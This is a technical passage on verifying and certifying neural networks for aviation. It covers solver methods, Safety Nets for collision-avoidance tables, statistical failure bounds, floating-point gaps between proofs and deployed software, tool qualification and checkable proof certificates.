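Setting the binary variable d to 1 forces the neuron's output h₁ to equal its input z, and setting d to 0 forces h₁ to be 0. Solving for binary and continuous variables together in this way is called mixed-integer programming, and the competition-winning verifier α,β-CROWN uses it for smaller networks.

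### Better bounds mean fewer cases

Strong verifiers seldom go through every case. They usually start with a better kind of bound, which keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. When z ranges from −1 to 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives:

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2

h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2

y ≤ x₁ + ½ ≤ 1.5

This bound of 1.5 exactly meets the limit, so it proves the property without any splitting. A stricter property, such as y ≤ 1.2, requires splitting into cases. If h₁ is inactive, the bound on h₂ already gives y ≤ 1, and the verifier can stop there. If h₁ is active, the bound is still 1.5, so the verifier also splits on h₂ and finds a maximum of 1 in both cases. It examines three final cases instead of four. This method, called branch and bound, avoids far more work in a large network, where settling one branch early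 can eliminate an enormous number of cases.

A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of x₂ in half, plain interval bounds are enough, because in each half one neuron can reach 1 but the other can't exceed 0.5. Cutting the range of x₁ in half doesn't work, because the bound for the upper half is still y ≤ 2. A verifier therefore needs good rules for choosing the next split. PyRAT, from CEA, splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, also records combinations of active and inactive neurons that led to a contradiction, so it doesn't try them again.

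### Why the work can double with every neuron

Two neurons give four cases, and each further neuron can double the number. The 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property of this kind is NP-complete. This means that engineers can check a proposed counterexample quickly, by running the network once, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

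The small network also helps show why the problem is so hard. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, then h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the neuron computes a logical AND. Subtracting an input from 1 gives a logical NOT. Networks can therefore compute any logic formula, and a verifier that was fast on every network could quickly determine whether any given formula has a solution. The full argument also has to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, which takes a few more neurons.

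Levy and Perl cite this result to support their limit of a few thousand neurons for exact verification. However, NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases and doesn't set a limit at any particular size. The difficulty also depends on the number of inputs. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off across a flat plane in the input space. Fifty planes divide a three-dimensional space into at most 20,876 pieces, so an HCAS network with three inputs and 50 neurons in its first layer has at most that many on/off combinations in that layer. With 50 or more inputs, as in any image network, all of the about 10¹⁵ combinations may be possible.

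A smaller input region can also make the proof easier. Suppose x₁ in the small network varies only between 0.8 and 1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. Both neurons are then always active, which leaves a single case to check. This is why a verifier may prove that a large image classifier tolerates tiny pixel changes, yet fail on a much smaller network when the region is wide.

### From Reluplex to the current competition

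Katz and colleagues showed with Reluplex, a solver they published in 2017, that exact proofs were possible for networks with a practical use. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, tries to repair the inconsistency, and splits the problem into cases only when repairs keep failing.

Reluplex proved φ3, the head-on property, for all 42 networks to which the property applied. This took about eight hours of computing and 52,000 splits. That is roughly 1,240 per network, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Other properties were harder. Reluplex proved φ1 for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four, and it never settled φ7, which the researchers tried on one network.

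Solvers have improved a great deal since then, mostly through better bounds and graphics processors. α,β-CROWN's developers say that a technique they added in 2025 more than halves the running time on one family of control problems. But Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of verifiers on collision avoidance that concluded no existing tool was both complete and scalable.

The networks in VNN-COMP 2025 ranged in size from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The difficulty of a proof depends on the input region as well as the network's size, so VGG-16's inclusion doesn't mean that verifiers can prove everything an engineer might want to know about a network that large.

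A timeout in the competition is weak evidence that a solver can't prove a property, because an applicant could let the solver run for weeks. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits for one benchmark can't add up to more than six hours. A benchmark with 100 instances therefore allows an average of at most 3.6 minutes each.

A high score is also weak evidence that the problem is solved. In 2025 the best tool on each benchmark received 100 points for that benchmark, even if the tool had settled only a small share of the instances. The competition needs such a rule to weight its benchmarks equally, but an applicant needs an answer for every property in its safety case, including any that no tool could settle.

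The scoring also affects how reliable the answers are. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an "unknown" or a timeout scores zero. A team that only wants to win should therefore guess whenever it is more than 93.75% sure. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. If no tool finds one, the organisers will normally accept the claim that the property holds. A false proof can therefore earn full marks when the violation is hard to find, which is when an unsound tool would do the most harm in a certification project.

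At least two of the seven tools ranked in 2025, SobolBox and Vanderbilt University's NNV, used methods that don't always produce a proof. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An applicant who chooses a tool from the rankings should therefore check which method produced each answer.

### Safety Nets: storing the network's mistakes

With a Safety Net, the network does not need to be perfect. Engineers compare the network with a trusted table and store the correct answer in a small backup table for every input where the network is wrong or has not been proved correct. In flight, the system looks in the backup table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

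Damour and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021 for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu, in the study that divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes. According to Christensen and colleagues, a fast bound-propagation tool called DeepPoly checked each box first, and two slower solvers, Reluplex and Planet, tried the boxes it couldn't settle. The two best designs agreed with the original table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. Their networks took up roughly 122 MB and 218 MB, while the backup tables needed only 162 kB and 39 kB.

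In a larger study published in August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built Safety Nets for HCAS and for VCAS, a similar system that tells pilots to climb or descend. They varied the networks' activation function, depth and width, and trained each design five times. Networks did better when they learned only which advisory was best instead of a score for every advisory. The final HCAS networks have three hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the VCAS networks have five.

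| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the backup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per answer on a workstation processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems would fit in the 512 MB of a recent flight management computer. Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that a full ACAS X table needs, which makes the saving for HCAS almost 1,000-fold. But HCAS is much simpler than ACAS X. It has 2,151,680 grid points, and since the Safety Net returns only an advisory, an ordinary table could store each answer in one byte. That table would need about 2 MiB, less than half as much as the Safety Net, and would be correct at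 every grid point. A similar table for VCAS would need about 35 MiB.

The method could still be useful in a real system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full ACAS Xu grid would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for one HCAS network. At that size, a network could save a lot of memory if its error rate stayed low. The VCAS backup table is also stored inefficiently, and they estimate that a more compact format would reduce the whole system to about 20 MiB. They describe their results as a demonstration of the method, and it seems best to read the memory figures that way too.

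### Every point in a region, or every point on a grid

Damour and colleagues proved agreement over continuous boxes, which include every input between the grid points, but only for one value of the time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues checked only the grid points for HCAS, but did so for all eight values of that time.

Agreement on a grid doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour between its points. Consider this network with one input:

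f(x) = 10 · [ReLU(x − 0.4) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 0.6)]

It returns 0 at x = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Someone who checked only those points would conclude that it always returns 0, but at x = 0.5 it returns 1.

The DLR system prevents such surprises by rounding every input to the nearest grid point before it looks up an answer. The networks never receive anything in between, so checking the grid covers every input they can get. However, the answer for the rounded input may not suit the real encounter. The bearing grid has steps of 9 degrees, so rounding can change a bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. The last two grid values for the time to closest approach are 40 and 60 seconds, so the system treats an intruder 51 seconds away as if it were 60. Earlier table-based systems interpolated between entries instead. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to continuous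 regions for future work.

### Does a Safety Net satisfy EASA's objectives?

Christensen and colleagues say that their method meets eleven objectives from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper "by construction", whichever network the engineers choose. The claim is convincing for some objectives and weak for others.

The case for formal verification is strongest for LM-10, which requires the applicant to verify the model against its requirements. If the requirement is to agree with the table at every grid point, checking every point proves that the model meets it. The case is also good for LM-04, on generalisation, when the system rounds its inputs, because no unseen grid points remain. However, in Proposed Issue 03, EASA splits LM-04 into one objective before training and another after it. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that statistical bounds are still too loose to meet the pre-training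 objective for large networks.

The case for LM-12, on the stability of the trained model, is much weaker, because the DLR check compares the system with the table at each point and never compares neighbouring points. If the bearing changes from 4.4 to 4.6 degrees, the system switches from the table entry for 0 degrees to the entry for 9 degrees. The advisory could then change completely while the system still agreed with the table. An applicant would have to examine the table for such jumps.

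LM-13, on robustness in adverse conditions, has a similar problem. The system can detect inputs outside the permitted range, but a faulty sensor can also report a wrong position within that range. The Safety Net will then return the correct advisory for the reported position rather than the actual one.

Engineers need to check the objectives for the converted model on the aircraft's own hardware, where rounding could change a close decision. This should be practical. At 20 microseconds per answer, a workstation can go through the whole HCAS grid in about 43 seconds, and VCAS would take roughly half an hour. Avionics computers are slower, but engineers could still repeat the check after every software change.

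Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper lets the applicant set acceptable levels of performance, so Christensen and colleagues go too far when they say that EASA requires correct outputs across the entire discretised input space. Their list of objectives is their own interpretation of the concept paper, and no authority has yet said whether it agrees.

### What failure-free tests can show

Proof and exhaustive checking both need a precise definition of the right answer, which a pedestrian detector doesn't have. Engineers can still label a sample of images, count the detector's mistakes and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate.

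Suppose the network makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true failure probability were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand trials without a failure support a claim of at most about three failures in a thousand. To support a claim of at most one in a billion, testers would need three billion trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion. If engineers retrain the network to fix the fault, testers must start counting again because the earlier trials tested a different network.

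Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight hour, so demonstrating it through flight would take three billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

Simulation is faster, but it still requires a discouraging number of trials. Under the pessimistic assumption that any wrong answer could be catastrophic, a network that gives an answer every second must have an error probability of at most about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ per answer, and showing this takes 11 trillion trials. At the speed of the HCAS networks, one workstation would need about seven years, but a large cluster could finish in days. Finding 11 trillion independent situations that represent real flights is harder. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so they don't count as independent trials, and simulated images can omit the conditions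 that cause failures in service.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl want to make such bounds part of certification. In the first stage of their process, an authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, over which it applies. In the second, the developer tests the network and receives a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ.

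The tests use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer for each copy. It then checks whether those scores follow a normal distribution, rescales them if they don't, and uses the fitted curve to estimate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs in one category, such as images of pedestrians, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

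Separating the two stages is a good idea because an acceptable failure rate is a judgement about risk, and a developer should not be free to choose it after seeing the test results. The tools also don't need access to the network's weights, and they are fast. On the small ACAS Xu networks, Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of the exact probabilities in less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

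But an error of 1% is far too large for a target of one in a billion. In a normal distribution, an event that rare lies about six standard deviations from the average. A sample of 1,000 disturbed images would typically contain one or two scores beyond three standard deviations and none near six. The certificate would therefore depend on the shape of the curve in a region where the developer has no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the sample could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and that the scores are sometimes not normally distributed even after rescaling.

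The paper also proposes using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. Its example is a target of one in a billion with 99% confidence, but it doesn't give the resulting sample size. A margin of one in a billion would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which is far too many to test. The zero-failure rule needs only about 4.6 billion at the same confidence, but the network must pass every trial.

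The case study, an emergency braking system for cars, sets risk budgets for glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise but doesn't report a measured failure rate. It also tests disturbances only around images that the network classifies correctly, so a pedestrian whom the network misses in the undisturbed image is left out of the calculation. A usable certificate would have to count those mistakes too. The proposal is probably more practical for modest failure rates, such as one in 10,000, than for the target it takes from aviation.

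### MLEAP's findings on robustness

EASA's MLEAP project compared these kinds of evidence on its three aviation use cases. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in *MLEAP* (2024) that current methods can verify most robustness and stability properties only locally, except for some networks with few inputs. This agrees with the solver results. The conclusion is somewhat more credible because Numalis, which presented the project's robustness work, sells formal methods for AI and has no obvious reason to understate what they can do.

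The project rates formal methods as suitable for checking the stability of a trained model and for showing that a system can't reach a dangerous state. It rates statistical methods as suitable for checking stability and better than formal methods for measuring bias and variance, but unsuitable where the applicant needs a strong guarantee about reachable states. Field trials and expert judgement give less confidence, and the project suggests keeping them for less critical uses. The project made these general assessments before its experiments. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining methods and note that most formal tools are still academic.

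The experiments showed that measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of disturbance. In the speech recognition work, the team changed the speed of recordings of air traffic control messages. According to slides from the final event (EASA, 2024), testing one kind of noise is not enough to assess robustness. A model may also be less robust to noise for some accents than for others, so an average can hide a serious weakness.

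The team also found that verification can help identify mislabeled training examples. A verifier can measure how far each example can change before the network's output changes, and an unusually small margin may mean the label is wrong. Engineers can correct the label and retrain, which improves the network even if the proof is never used for certification.

The generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. According to EASA, the project's preliminary findings helped shape Issue 02, which may partly explain why that document is cautious about both generalisation bounds and formal methods.

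### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether engineers can define the right answer and how many inputs they have to cover.

| | Proof over a region | Checking every grid point | Statistical bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Few inputs or small regions, with a property written as a formula | A finite set of inputs with a trusted answer for each | Tasks where people can label examples but can't write a definition |
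| Result | The property holds for every input in the region | Every listed input has a known result | The failure rate is below a limit, with a stated confidence |
| Main weakness | The solver may run out of time | Behaviour between points is unknown unless the system rounds its inputs | Very low failure rates need an impractical number of trials |
| Example | The head-on property φ3 | HCAS | A pedestrian detector |

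When exhaustive checking is possible, it is usually the best place to start, because it is simple and the result is easy to explain to an authority. If the system also uses inputs between the grid points, engineers need proofs for those regions. Statistics are the main option for perception, but they aren't sufficient on their own at the most critical levels, so the applicant would also need to limit the harm a wrong answer can do, for example with an independent sensor.

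A **timeout** leaves the property undecided and should never count as a pass, no matter how many tests the network has passed in the same region. Engineers can divide the region into smaller boxes, which tightens the bounds and often lets the solver decide the property for most of them. They can also try another solver. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the leading verifiers complement one another. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other could not. If some boxes remain undecided, the applicant can use a table or a simpler algorithm in those boxes, as in a Safety Net. Otherwise, the applicant has to exclude those conditions from its claim or train a network that is easier to verify.

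A **counterexample** is more informative. Engineers should first run that exact input through the network to confirm the violation is real, and then ask whether the encounter could happen in service. The input region is probably too wide if the encounter couldn't happen. If it could happen but experts consider the network's answer reasonable, as with φ2, the property needs to change.

If the network violates a property at one input, it probably does so at nearby inputs too, so correcting that one point is not enough. The verification tool NNV can sometimes calculate the complete set of inputs that violate the property, which shows engineers how far the problem extends. They can then use a fallback for those inputs or retrain the network. Retraining may fix the fault, but they then have to prove every earlier property again.

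## Making the proof hold for the software that is deployed

A proof can stop applying even when nobody retrains the network. Engineers convert a model several times between the training computer and the aircraft, and each conversion can change what the model computes. A verifier usually analyses only one version of the model.

### From the training computer to the aircraft

Suppose engineers have trained one of the HCAS networks in PyTorch, a machine learning framework, and want to run it on an avionics processor.

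Engineers start by switching the network from training mode to normal use, because some layers behave differently in the two modes. Dropout, for example, randomly turns neurons off during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. If dropout stays on after training, the network can give different answers to the same input. Engineers can detect this by running one input several times.

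Next, engineers export the network to an ONNX file. Cima and colleagues warn that two programs may use different default settings for the same operation or treat edge cases differently. Engineers can convert the file back, compare the result with the original network, and run both versions on the same inputs. Verifiers work from the ONNX file, so the network they analyse at least includes any mistake made before this point.

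Engineers may then make the model smaller or faster. Some optimisations, such as calculating constants in advance, leave the mathematical function unchanged. Pruning removes weights or neurons, and quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits, so both usually produce a different function. Cima and colleagues describe an experiment in which pruning removed about 30% of the arithmetic from the image classifier VGG-16, and its error rate fell from 6.75% to 6.60%. A few changed answers hardly affect an average error rate, so the pruned network could still violate a property that the original satisfied. Cima and colleagues suggest pruning and quantising during training, so that engineers can evaluate the resulting network before they convert it.

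A compiler then turns the model into instructions for the processor. It may change the order of additions or merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Libraries for graphics processors offer several algorithms for the same layer and can automatically select the fastest. These choices make no difference in exact arithmetic, but on a real processor they can change the last digits of the result.

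The target processor may also use lower precision than the training computer, or divide a sum among parallel units that finish in an unpredictable order. To detect such differences, engineers have to run the compiled software on that processor and compare its outputs with the ONNX model's.

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) calls for separate evidence of performance during development, for the finished model and for its executable version. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would also prefer applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment. This is sensible because checking that environment thoroughly would be an enormous job. The training framework TensorFlow contained more than 9,500 C++ files in 2021.

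### Why a correct proof can fail on a real processor

Most verifiers prove statements about real numbers, but processors store numbers with a limited number of digits. Single precision, a common format, has 24 significant binary digits. Just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) it can represent only even numbers. Consider the sum:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

If the processor works from left to right, adding 1 to 16,777,216 should give 16,777,217. Single precision can't store that number, so the processor rounds it back to 16,777,216, and the answer is 0. If the processor subtracts before adding 1, the answer is 1. Double precision, which has more digits, gives 1 in either order.

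Suppose a neuron computes this sum, and the property requires an output of at least 0.5. The property is true for real numbers, so a sound verifier can prove it, but software that adds from left to right in single precision will violate it.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this problem. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. Depending on the result, the network either works normally or gives wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision but only 0.11% in single precision.

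Eight verifiers were tested in ten configurations, each on a network designed to misbehave at a precision the verifier didn't use. None of the ten configurations reliably detected the fault.

The output of other versions depended on the order of the additions. One gave wrong answers on a graphics processor when classifying images one at a time, but worked normally when classifying ten together. All ten configurations caught that network. Six missed a subtler one, which gave wrong answers in one of the eight computing environments tested. All ten missed the version that was hardest to detect, but it gave no wrong answers in the eight environments, so that failure remains theoretical.

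*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented a way to find inputs that expose incorrect results from complete verifiers. It also showed that an attacker who could change the network's weights or architecture could make CROWN, an incomplete verifier, produce incorrect results.

These experiments show that a false guarantee is possible, but not how often one occurs by accident. An ordinary trained network is unlikely to contain two weights as large as 16 million that cancel each other out, and its rounding errors are usually tiny. These errors matter mainly when the network barely satisfies the property, for example when two advisories have almost equal scores. An applicant that buys a network from a supplier should also consider deliberate tampering.

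### Closing the gap, and what it costs

Engineers can verify the floating-point model directly. Szász and colleagues show that simple bound propagation remains sound if it follows the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the deployed software. This method suits avionics code with a fixed order of execution better than code running on a graphics processor. Because the verifier has to match the software closely, a new compiler setting could require a new proof. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses floating-point execution, for one type of robustness certificate.

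They could instead deploy and verify a **quantised model** that uses only integers. Integer addition gives the same answer in any order, as long as no total is too large for the processor to store. However, Cima and colleagues explain that quantised networks often switch back to floating-point numbers for some operations, which brings back rounding errors. Quantisation can also make the proof harder. An ordinary ReLU has two straight pieces, but 8-bit rounding turns its output into a staircase of up to 256 levels, and the verifier has to account for the steps.

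A third option is to keep the existing proof and **bound the difference** between the two models. If the deployed network's output is always within ε of the original's, engineers can prove a slightly stricter property of the original. To guarantee y ≤ 1.5 in the aircraft, they prove y ≤ 1.5 − ε for the original. For the head-on property φ3, some other advisory must beat "clear of conflict" by more than 2ε in the original, because each score could shift by up to ε.

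The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how this works for quantisation. If engineers store its first-layer weights and biases, which lie between −1 and 1, in 8 bits, the 256 available values are 2/255 apart and rounding moves each number by at most 0.0039. Two weights affect h₁, so it can change by at most 0.0078. Two weights and a bias affect h₂, so it can change by at most 0.0118. The output y then changes by less than 0.02. Since the original output never exceeds 1, the quantised network's output stays below 1.02, well under 1.5.

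Engineers can also bound floating-point errors without knowing the order of the additions. For an ordinary sum in single precision, the error is at most roughly:

number of roundings × 2⁻²⁴ × sum of the terms' absolute values

A neuron with 50 inputs and a bias involves at most 51 roundings in a row, so its error is at most about three millionths of that sum. The sum with 16,777,216 has two roundings, and the absolute values of its terms add up to about 33.6 million, so the bound is about 4. Engineers could conclude only that the answer lies between −3 and 5, so they would correctly refuse to certify that it is at least 0.5.

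Using this bound avoids having to find the worst order of additions, which Szász and colleagues suspect is an NP-hard problem. But the bound is less precise, and because errors from each layer pass through the next layer's weights, it may be too loose to use in a deep network. It also doesn't apply if the library replaces ordinary sums with a faster algorithm.

A **verified compiler** guards against errors introduced during compilation. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the C source. It doesn't rearrange floating-point operations to make them faster, so engineers know which order to analyse. They still have to show that the C code matches the ONNX file. CompCert doesn't compile for graphics processors, and the programs it produces usually run somewhat slower than those from compilers that optimise more aggressively.

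Engineers also need **equivalence tests on the target**, because the analyses above might miss a faulty driver or two swapped inputs. They run the same inputs through the ONNX model and the installed software and record the largest difference. If the system rounds its inputs to a finite grid, as the Safety Net for HCAS does, they can test every case. Otherwise, the largest difference they observe is only an estimate of ε, since an untested input could produce a larger one. These tests may take a long time because flight hardware isn't designed to process large test sets quickly.

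For a small network, the most practical approach is probably to combine simple code that has a fixed order of operations, a calculated bound on rounding error, and extensive tests on the target hardware. This approach is much harder to apply to a large vision network on a graphics processor, because the error bounds are looser and the order of operations may vary.

### Qualifying the solver

An applicant also has to justify trusting the verifier. The rules are in DO-330, the tool qualification standard that accompanies DO-178C. Cima and colleagues explain that DO-178C, like EASA's concept paper, requires qualification only when nobody verifies the tool's output.

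DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on the software's DAL and on the harm a faulty tool could do. At DAL C, a model compiler needs TQL-3 because it could insert an error into the aircraft's software, while a verifier needs only TQL-5 because it can only fail to detect one. At DAL A, the verifier needs TQL-4 if the applicant also uses its results to omit other checks, and TQL-5 otherwise. The compiler that converts the network could therefore be harder to qualify than the verifier that proves the network's properties.

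At TQL-5, the applicant states what it needs the tool to do and shows that the tool does it in the environment where engineers will use it. Tests with known answers may not expose the rare numerical errors that lead to false proofs. The applicant also has to justify that the method is sound, but it doesn't need the developer's internal records. TQL-4 also requires evidence about how the tool was developed, which university research groups probably don't keep.

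Proving the solver itself correct would avoid relying on tests, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a mature verifier as a complex library for several platforms, and directly verifying it as close to infeasible. The Rocq-NN-Roll prover has been formally proved correct, but Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report in *PICID* that it handles networks of only a few neurons.

Competition teams update their solvers often, and an applicant that has qualified one version must assess the next before relying on it. Some solvers also use outside software. Marabou, for example, can run faster with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but an applicant that uses Gurobi would have to include it in the qualification.

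### A proof that a smaller program can check

Applicants may be able to avoid qualifying the solver by checking each of its answers. A counterexample is easy to check, but when the answer is that a property holds, the solver needs to supply a certificate, which is a record of the proof that another program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that engineers then have to verify only the checker, which is much simpler than the solver.

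The two-neuron network again makes a good example. The property is that y never exceeds 1.5, and the certificate divides the proof into four cases. When both neurons are active, the network's equations are:

y − h₁ − h₂ = 0

h₁ − x₁ + x₂ = 0

h₂ − x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 0

The certificate for this case is a list of multipliers, here 1, 1 and 1. The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds them up, which gives:

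y − 2x₁ + 1 = 0

A violation would require y to exceed 1.5, and x₁ is at most 1. The left side would then be more than 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5, so it couldn't equal zero. This rules out a violation when both neurons are active. The checker repeats the calculation for the other cases and confirms that no case is missing.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The solver has to search for the cases and multipliers, while the checker only does simple arithmetic. But the certificate may contain a huge number of cases. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that a method for always producing short certificates would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in computer science.

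That paper added certificates to Marabou and tested them on 113 ACAS Xu queries, each combining a network with a property that Marabou had proved. Producing the certificates increased the running time by 5.7% on average. The checker rejected the certificates for 77 of more than 1.46 million cases. A slower solver with more reliable arithmetic then proved all 77, each in under 20 seconds, confirming Marabou's conclusions.

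The low overhead came with restrictions. The researchers turned off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce certificates, and according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the certificate mode still supported only some of the solver's features. Later work tried to make certificates smaller. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes unnecessary steps from the proof, which adds 7–20% to the running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proves the property for a simplified network, then adds a proof that the result also applies to the original.

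### How many proofs survive the check

PICID, a newer tool built on Marabou, writes certificates in Alethe, a standard format that the independent checker Carcara can read. With the original Marabou, writing Alethe certificates took 1.18 to 1.6 times as long as using its native proof mode on queries where the property held. The table shows PICID's results on 16 processor cores.

| Benchmark | Neurons per network | Queries proved | Certificate fully checked | Gaps or errors found | Check ran out of time or memory | No certificate |
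|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 110 | 98 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Cersyve | 64–198 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 128 | 263 | 216 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST FC | 512–1,024 | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Isac and colleagues say that more than 99% of the certificates were valid, but that figure covers only the checks that finished. Of the 598 queries that PICID reported as proved, 527 (88%) had a fully checked certificate. Most of the others had no certificate because PICID solved them during preprocessing, before it began recording the proof.

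On ACAS Xu, PICID took about 10 minutes on average to prove a query and 17 to check the proof, which seems practical for a certification project. NeuralSAT, a faster solver, proved 135 of the ACAS Xu queries in little more than a minute each, but only 58 of its certificates passed a full check, and those checks took much longer. An applicant currently has to choose between settling more properties and having more certificates it can check.

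The certificates also exposed an error by the solver PICID, which wrongly reported that one property held. Its certificate had gaps in the cases the solver may have gotten wrong. An engineer who looked only at PICID's answer would have accepted the false result.

Checkers have limitations too. Carcara uses exact arithmetic and has far less code than PICID, but nobody has formally verified it. Marabou's certificates have a verified checker, but it doesn't support some basic optimisations and so works only for small networks. NeuralSAT's checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could introduce the same kind of error it is meant to catch.

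Even a perfect checker wouldn't catch errors in PICID's preprocessing, which translates the network and property into the equations the checker starts from. If the translation is wrong, the certificate may be a valid proof about the wrong network. The certificates also assume exact real-number arithmetic, so the applicant still needs a bound on the rounding error in the deployed software. PICID handles only ReLU networks, and the largest in these tests had 1,024 neurons, far fewer than a typical vision network.

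Under DO-178C's rule on unchecked output, an applicant could argue that it needs to qualify only the checker and the translation step, and can change solvers freely. This would save a lot of work, but there seems to be no public case of an authority accepting this argument for a neural network.

### A checklist for the installed software

An applicant has to connect the proof to the exact program in the aircraft. A cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents, helps with this because in practice any change to the file produces a different code. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not that a conversion preserved the network's behaviour, so the checklist also needs test results and error bounds.

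The VNN-COMP reports are a useful model for how to identify a solver. For Marabou, *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists the exact code revision, the processor type and the optional Gurobi licence.

| Item | What to record | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Hashes of the ONNX file, property, input scaling, certificate, generated code and installed program | Proving one network and installing another |
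| Conversion | Export tool, compiler, versions and settings; inputs used for equivalence tests and the largest difference found | An unnoticed change after the proof |
| Arithmetic | Precision, rounding rules, order of operations and quantisation settings; the bound ε and the margin in the proved property | Applying a proof about real numbers to rounded results |
| Solver | Exact code revision, settings, outside libraries and hardware | Being unable to repeat the proof |
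| Checker | Version and result for each property, with every gap, unfinished check and step outside the certificate | Treating an incomplete proof as complete |
| Platform | Processor, drivers, libraries, number of parallel threads and number of inputs processed together | Assuming that results from one computer apply to another |

If the manufacturer changes the processor, EASA expects an analysis of which objectives to reassess, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report. The certificate remains valid because it concerns the ONNX file, but engineers have to repeat the tests on the new processor and check that the rounding bound still applies. If ε now exceeds the margin in the proved property, they need a new proof with a larger margin.

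## Recording how the component was built and verified

Hashes and error bounds connect a proof to the installed software, but they don't show how the engineers chose the properties to prove. An authority that receives ten proved properties can't tell whether the engineers wrote only those ten, or wrote fourteen and dropped the four that failed. It also can't tell whether they chose the input region before or after seeing the solver's results. Medicine had a similar problem with researchers who published only their successful trials, which is one reason researchers now usually must register trials before starting them.

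Proofs, tests and measurements of a finished component are product evidence. A proof's value also depends on process evidence, which is the record of how engineers specified, trained, verified and changed the component. This record gives an authority reasons to believe that the proved property expresses the requirement, that the input region used in the proof matches real operating conditions, and that the engineers dealt with failures instead of discarding them.

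Agogino and colleagues define evidence as something the development work produces, accompanied by verifiable statements of fact. A training log becomes evidence when an engineer states, for example, that the training program never read the test data, and a reviewer can confirm this from the log.

### The records, in the order a project produces them

1. Data lineage: the source of each example, every change engineers made to it, who labelled it, and whether it went into the training, validation or test set.
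2. Coverage of the operational design domain (ODD): the parameters and their ranges, how much data falls in each part, and the reason for leaving any part out.
3. Training configuration: the network's design, the version of the training code, the settings, the random seed, and every candidate the team trained, including those it rejected.
4. Property versions and approvals: the hazard behind each property, its exact formula, every later change, and who approved the change and why.
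5. Counterexamples and their resolution: the exact input, the network's output, and what the engineers changed as a result.
6. Solver timeouts: each query the solver didn't settle, the time limit, and what protects the aircraft for those inputs instead.
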